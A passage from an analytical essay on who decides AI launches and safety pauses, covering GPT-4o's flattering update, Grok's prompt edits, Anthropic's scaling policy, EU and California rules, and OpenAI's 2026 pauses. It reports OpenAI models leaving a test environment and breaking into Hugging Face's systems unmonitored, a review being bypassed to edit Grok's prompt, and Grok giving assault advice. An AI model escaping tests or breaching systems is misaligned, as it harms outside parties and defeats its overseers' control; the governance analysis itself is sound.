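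The promise to block launches on testers' judgment is much harder to check, since the public rarely learns about an update that a company holds back. OpenAI's priorities later in 2025 give some reason to doubt it. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the fuller text of the article that Low reposted, executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could make it better. The article doesn't describe this as a safety concern.

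OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from carrying too much weight. These statements could both be true even if OpenAI was using the feedback signals more. In May 2025 OpenAI had concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but a year later its governance framework allowed lighter evaluations for updated models.

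### Grok's unauthorised edit

Changing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model, and one person can do it. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly on his social network, X, when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) mentions one such question, about the New York Knicks' roster.

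The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and values. The company already required a review of prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it as saying that the review "was circumvented in this incident".

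In response, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to monitor Grok's answers (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*).

Outsiders had reasons to be wary. Neowin noted that xAI didn't disclose who had made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had given a similar explanation in February, when he blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change that blocked results saying Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.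 The researcher DiResta thought publishing the prompts could be either a positive step or "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

As Gold pointed out in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, the edit also matched a claim that Musk has often made and that a South African court and experts have rejected. That doesn't show Musk knew about the edit, since an employee may have made it to please him. But even if xAI's explanation is entirely true, unapproved edits had reached the public twice in three months.

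### Grok's antisemitic posts

The July incident followed a public complaint by Musk. On 17 June he called one of Grok's answers about right-wing violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 6 July xAI published a rewritten prompt, in which it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

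On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users advice on breaking into a named man's house and assaulting him. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X that afternoon and removed the "politically incorrect" line the same night, according to the GitHub logs Saeedy examined.

On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, engineers had updated software through which Grok receives its instructions, and that the update had unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions separately and blamed three of them, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. It said these had led Grok to copy the extremism of the users who tagged it. Engadget's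 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. xAI also said it had tested Grok on simulated versions of the posts that triggered the behaviour, and had added monitoring and further pre-release checks.

The apology did not mention the line xAI had deliberately added on 6 July. KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for "horrific behavior"* reported that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. He said Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges without provocation.

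The timing somewhat favours xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came two days after xAI deliberately added its instruction to be politically incorrect but only hours after the software update. The two causes may also have combined, because during those hours Grok had both that instruction and a similar but cruder old one. xAI restored its newer instruction on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, so it evidently didn't think that instruction was the main problem.

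The remedies from May were little use here. Anyone could read the published prompt, but it did not include the old instructions, which reached Grok by another route. To catch them, xAI would have needed to check the complete text that Grok received on X, including everything the software added. xAI continued to publish its prompts, and Willison (2025) recorded further changes that the company shared on GitHub in mid-July, including one to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

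### What a senior reviewer would have seen

Requiring approval from somebody more senior is a natural response to failures like these, but it might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. A vice-president or chief executive would probably have seen strong test scores, a rise in daily use, and a remark that some testers found the model slightly off. Most executives would approve an update on that evidence, and one may have approved this update.

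Altman had information that the testers may have lacked. In March he and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into them. If someone had compared those emails with the Model Behavior team's complaint, both would have looked more serious. This is an argument for involving senior leaders, but only if they compare the two warnings themselves rather than just sign off on a summary.

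Senior leaders also kept GPT-4o in use after they knew about the danger. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after an outcry. In October Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, but OpenAI didn't retire it until February 2026. It did so partly because staff found the model's harmful effects hard to contain, according to people briefed on the decision, cited in To Vima. OpenAI (2026) said users had needed more time to move their work to other models. Some users credited GPT-4o with saving their lives, so keeping it for a while is defensible. But senior leaders were weighing popularity against harm, much as the people who launched HH had done.

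An executive reviewer would not have seen Grok's May edit, because whoever made it bypassed the review. Adding a more senior reviewer doesn't make a review harder to bypass. Software can do that by blocking publication of a prompt until a second person, who can be another engineer, has approved it.

The pressure behind the July prompt came from Musk, the most senior person at xAI. WBUR (2025) recounted that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. The Decoder reported that, in a New York Times analysis of 41 political questions, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them by 11 July. Requiring Musk's final approval would probably not have stopped a change he had publicly asked for.

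If the software update that added the old instructions reached an executive at all, it would have looked like a routine technical change. An engineer could have spotted the instructions in a minute by printing out the full prompt before and after the update.

### Letting a tester block a launch

A company could instead let any qualified tester block a launch, much as any sailor on a carrier's deck can stop work. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose ten testers each independently object to one sound update in ten. About 65% of sound updates would draw at least one objection. If an objection holds up the launch for three days, the average delay per sound update would be about two days. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so the delays would add up to about ten days a year.

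Three days would have been long enough to run the 200 business plans through HH. Somebody would then have to decide whether to lift the block. If the head of the product could lift it the same afternoon, the decision would probably be based on usage figures again, so it should go to someone who reads the testers' transcripts and isn't responsible for those figures. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches on qualitative evidence, but that promise is weaker than this arrangement because it gives no individual tester the right to block a launch.

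Perhaps no one would have used the right in April. The testers who thought HH was slightly off may not have thought it bad enough to stop, and OpenAI's account mentions no request for a delay. However, the Slack channel suggests that at least some of them cared enough to try to stop it.

At xAI, the rule would have made no difference in May, because no tester saw the edit. A tester could have objected to the prompt of 6 July, but only by opposing the company's owner, which few people would do without strong job protection. The old instructions added on 7 July would have been easier to oppose, since nobody wanted them, but testers would first have had to try the updated system on real posts.

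When changes take effect in minutes, the authority to switch a system off may matter more than the authority to block its release. xAI says it noticed Grok's offensive replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't disable Grok on X until 3:13 pm, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew of the problem. One person monitoring Grok with the authority to turn it off could have stopped it immediately.

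## Written rules on who decides: Anthropic, the EU and California

OpenAI has not named the people who approved the GPT-4o update, and xAI has not named whoever edited Grok's prompt. Decision-makers are easier to identify when a company assigns each decision to a person or body in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and can change them, but it also has legal duties under newer European Union and California rules that it can't change.

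### Who does what at Anthropic

The policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the models' benefits justify those dangers.

| Step | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- |
| Assess the risks and draft the report | Anthropic's subject experts |
| Criticise the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
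| Decide whether the assessment is adequate, and whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Also approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism | The board and the Trust |
| Read the report without redactions | At least 200 employees |
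| Change the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the Trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models and is hard to ignore. But he is not the independent technical authority that the Columbia board recommended, because he has a large stake in the company's research and commercial success.

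The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has mostly indirect influence through its power to choose directors. By August 2026 it had not used its new power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

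Staff criticism of a draft goes to the chief executive and the officer along with the report, and then to the board and the Trust. If a manager softened a reviewer's warning, these leaders could still read the original, provided the reviewer had put it in the formal feedback. This would have been useful at Google, where Bard's reviewers reportedly said a manager had softened their warning.

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board on all reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly,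 but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic also published an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a violation, which should suit people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

Because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably fall outside it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

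Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment that GovAI describes as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced it with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other recommends what the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list if its rivals don't.

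Its reason is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals' models pose a 5% risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's would add 1 percentage point. If Anthropic's research and example lowered the rivals' risk to 3.5%, the total would be 4.5%, below the 5% without Anthropic. If they lowered it only to 4.5%, the total would be 5.5%, above it. Nobody can measure how much Anthropic lowers its rivals' risk, and the people estimating it work for a company that earns money by continuing to develop models.

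Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait if at least one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the more likely case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) paraphrased the marginal-risk defence as "you should see the other guy".

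Requiring the board and the Trust to approve such a defence is a sensible answer, because they have the least to gain from accepting what is the most tempting argument. They would still depend largely on Anthropic's staff for information about competitors.

Critics can fairly ask whether standards eroded here as they came closer to being applied. The policy's history has smaller examples. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, but so were the reasons NASA's engineers had each time they accepted more O-ring damage. However, Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, and its executives need the board's agreement to make them, whereas Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint.

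### Precautionary safeguards in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first serious test of the older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That version allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were far enough below certain thresholds. Otherwise the company had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which meant stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

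On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. It had not concluded that the model had crossed it. Anyone who wanted weaker safeguards had to prove that they were enough, which nobody could do. Before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof had instead been on the engineers who wanted to delay.

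This shows that a written rule can settle an uncertain case in favour of caution. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders would have accepted a long delay, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready for the model to launch with. Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had also made the standard a little easier to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk.

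Senior leaders' decisions about safeguards also have to be applied in every system that runs the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's rules allow exemptions for trusted users, and contractors are less of a danger than the public, but eleven months is a long time for a gap in one of the company's main safeguards. The executives who approved the safeguards could not have found this gap from reports on how well the filters worked where they were switched on.

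### Asking sixteen employees

By February 2026 Anthropic's tests no longer helped much in deciding whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do AI research by itself. The threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the model's scores had roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule this out. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees. The Takeoff Intel team assessed the risk, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised its report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

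According to the card, none of the 16 people surveyed believed that the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later saw the questions and found this result less reassuring than it sounds. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

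Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR wrote that it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one of the five gave no direct answer.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The survey was titled "ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and employees read at the start that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out. The table containing the key question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this largely on its own tests and months of public use. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR published this review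 on 8 May, about three months after the model's release.

Outsiders had raised similar doubts in February. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but said Anthropic was "marking their own homework". He saw potential for groupthink and social pressure when only 11 of 16 people had given a clear answer at first.

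### Pooling knowledge or spreading responsibility

There is a good case for asking staff, because people who work with a model all day notice failures that no test records. They know much more about it than a chief executive who tried it for an afternoon. Hayek thought a central authority would miss this kind of scattered, practical knowledge.

If 16 employees all say that a model has not crossed the threshold, their agreement could be very strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how independent their answers are. Suppose the model has crossed it, but each employee has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If all 16 judge independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. If they have discussed the model so much that they amount to three independent judges, the chance is 0.7³, or about 34%.

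The follow-up reduced the survey's value further, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but the selection is a problem even without pressure.

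Employees also estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, according to system card figures reported in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). The wide range may reflect different kinds of work, or people may have been guessing. Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR suspects that people are poor judges of their productivity gains. An executive would learn more from the full range and the reasons behind it than from an average.

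Two named people made the decision, so the survey did not formally spread responsibility. It still could have done so in practice, because an employee with doubts could assume that 15 colleagues and two executives would catch a mistake, and the executives could point to the 16 employees. But each respondent had more influence than a single student did in the mouse experiment in Bonn, because one worrying answer was enough to prompt a follow-up.

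The result also mattered less because Anthropic had already met or promised to meet both requirements of the higher threshold. Opus 4.6 had the required ASL-3 security. The threshold also required a detailed argument about the danger of the model pursuing aims of its own, and Anthropic had promised a report to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. An employee could therefore answer "yes" without asking colleagues to cancel a launch, which probably made honesty easier. This arrangement is a good way to handle a judgment that nobody can make reliably.

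On balance, the survey pooled less knowledge than its headline result suggested, mostly because of how Anthropic designed and reported it. METR recommended asking more people, letting them give any percentage, and wording the questions neutrally, all of which would take little effort. Research on accountability suggests that respondents might also think harder if they knew beforehand that an informed outsider would read their reasons.

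The system card describes another weakness that a survey can't fix. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but it warned that teams in a hurry might accept changes they didn't fully understand.

### Holding back Mythos

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, although no rule required it to. It made this decision because the model did much better than Opus 4.6 on many tests. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

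Anthropic stated in the system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the online discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one view was that the policy had therefore failed to stop a release that even Anthropic considered unwise. A commenter replied that the model might pose a specific threat that the policy was not meant to cover. According to the Opus 4.6 card, the policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which supports the commenter's explanation. But the criticism still partly stands, because Anthropic's main safety policy set no conditions on release for the ability that apparently worried the company most.

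The decision is some of the better evidence for giving senior leaders discretion. Leaders saw a danger their rules didn't cover and gave up some sales because of it. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the policy, and the same discretion would have allowed a wider release.

When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* separately accuses the company of failing to do this on time. Part of the argument is about when a model released only to selected partners counts as publicly deployed. Anthropic revised the rule on these analyses in May. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret terms like “publicly deployed”, so an officer who wanted to launch quickly could also choose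 the reading that suited them. A complaint about that officer would go to a board member.

The interpretation of Anthropic's policy became more important in November. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined as progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, twice that rate means two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

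Both statements can be true, but the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether that requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but no particular model has. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work by agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

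On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Leaders who can start a pause at their own discretion can end it just as easily, which is a good reason to ask legislators to act.

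### Three lines

Regulators who want companies to assign responsibility for risk can borrow the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes and banks and many other large firms use. The first line is the business units, which own the risks they create and manage them day to day. The second is specialists in risk or compliance, who set standards, support those units and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are working and report to the board, independently of management.

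At the company with the pharmacy chatbot, the head of the pharmacy team would be responsible for the risk of bad dosing advice. A risk officer who didn't report to her would set the limit on faulty answers and look at Ines's transcripts. An auditor would pick some past launches and compare what the testers had found with what the decision-makers had read. The auditor wouldn't approve launches, but might discover that four conversations recommending a double dose had been reported to the decision-makers as "dosage wording issue".

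In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that this model could reveal risks that no one in an AI company was responsible for, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he added that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

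The third line is particularly useful when a company escalates only exceptions. Suppose a team wrongly labels 10% of its launches as low-risk and never sends them to the review board. An auditor who checks 20 of the team's launch labels at random will find at least one mistake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The team will also know that someone may check its labels.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if auditors can recognise bad practice. Few auditors can tell whether a test for biological weapons knowledge is any good. *Changing Banking for Good*, by the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), found that the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money.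 Adding lines, like adding reviewers, can spread responsibility thinly unless each line has a different job and enough authority to do it.

### The EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies.

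The Safety and Security chapter requires companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
| --- | --- |
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
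| Owning the risks and managing them | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research, with specific duties passed down to operational managers |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not also run research, product development or similar core activities |
| Giving assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

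The last three rows closely follow the three lines model. The third matters most for the dispute over local decisions and escalation, because it calls for separation of roles as well as seniority. An executive such as Kaplan, who in 2024 was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, would fit poorly if the company counted him as the person monitoring risk and he also ran its research. A company can choose a different arrangement, but it then loses the presumption and has to defend its choice.

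Companies that sign must also promote what the code calls a healthy risk culture. Examples include letting staff challenge decisions, setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The code also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Staff surveys are better suited to this than to judging a model's abilities, because employees know best whether they are afraid to speak up.

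The code doesn't specify who must approve a launch. A chief executive can keep the final say, as at OpenAI, or delegate it to a product head, as long as the responsibilities related to the decision are clear.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, restrict a model or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

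### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its governance duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

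A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must publicly explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, brings in outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how internal governance ensures that all this happens. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

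Like the EU's code, SB 53 lets the company choose who decides, but it adds a penalty for ignoring the published procedure. If a developer wrote "the safety committee approves every new model" and then let an executive skip the committee, it would be breaking the law as well as its own policy.

This protection may not cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its promise to seek the Trust's approval in some cases is not necessarily part of the framework that California can enforce. SB 53 does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

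Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue limit, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. For the largest developers the fine is negligible, so the publicity from a case would probably hurt them more.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It also may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.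 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

Starting in January 2027, state officials must publish annual anonymised summaries of these disclosures and of safety incidents. Until then, there is no official count of how often employees have used the new protections.

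The law's definition of a catastrophe limits who can use these protections. It covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. Ines's four conversations about missed doses would not qualify. If her manager punished her for reporting them, she would have to rely on California's general employment law or on any protection her employer had promised.

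## OpenAI's pauses, cancelled release and dismissals in 2026

California and the EU both let a developer choose who approves a release, so most cases still depend on the company's own rules. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused training, released a model that it had placed at the highest danger level in its *Preparedness Framework*, cancelled that model's successor and dismissed three safety researchers.

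### The 2023 and 2025 rules

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The board's power to overrule the chief executive has not changed. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the first version that the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", and kept that wording in April 2025. The versions differ more in what information the directors receive without asking for it.

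| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
| Board's power | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |
| Reports to the board | Normally monthly, plus documentation without having to ask | The board's committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
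| Who appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks on capability tests | Audits by independent third parties | Outside evaluators, if OpenAI thinks a release needs them and they are available |
| Emergency drills | At least one a year recommended | No longer a priority |

OpenAI no longer promises its board regular reports in the framework, though it may still send them. A director who gets a report every month may spot a problem that nobody thought to mention. Without regular reports, directors must suspect that something is wrong before they request one, and OpenAI's directors had learned of the Bing trial in India only by accident.

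The rules for the most dangerous models also changed. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

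In 2023 OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that a model with Critical abilities would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can argue instead that its monitoring would catch a harmful action in time.

When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It therefore handled its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update beforehand.

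### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to MacRumors (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model did this on their own during internal benchmark testing. A release gate could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during internal testing.

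OpenAI gave some of the background in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely frontier reinforcement learning runs and its own staff's use of frontier models. It had left some other runs in which models could use tools unmonitored, apparently including benchmark tests. OpenAI seems not to have recognised that these tests were dangerous too.

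Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each affected research workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

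In effect, a central check replaced decisions that research teams had presumably made for themselves. This made sense because a team could vouch for its own experiment but not for the networks and services it shared with other teams. OpenAI later removed some shared services it considered potentially vulnerable. A single research team also could not have ordered all the others to pause.

A central check also creates a queue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 workloads need clearance and reviewers can clear 15 a day. The last one waits 20 days, and a team with a harmless experiment may wait as long as a team with a risky one. If 60 of the workloads are safety research and reviewers take them first, they all restart within four days. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved workloads to its more secure systems. Otherwise, a pause meant to improve safety could have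 delayed the research most likely to help.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI adopted these stricter safeguards without confirming that the model had the capability, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

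OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, which a White House official described as voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until a Critical standard existed, but OpenAI continued any work on Astra that met its new requirements. It could reasonably reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that the new requirements supplied the missing standard. But in that case the standard had the same weakness as NASA's limits on O-ring erosion, because OpenAI wrote it when a valuable model had to meet it and the temptation to make it achievable was strongest.

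On 18 August OpenAI reported that the stricter rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said that a significant number of workloads were still paused. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, but it did not quantify the delays.

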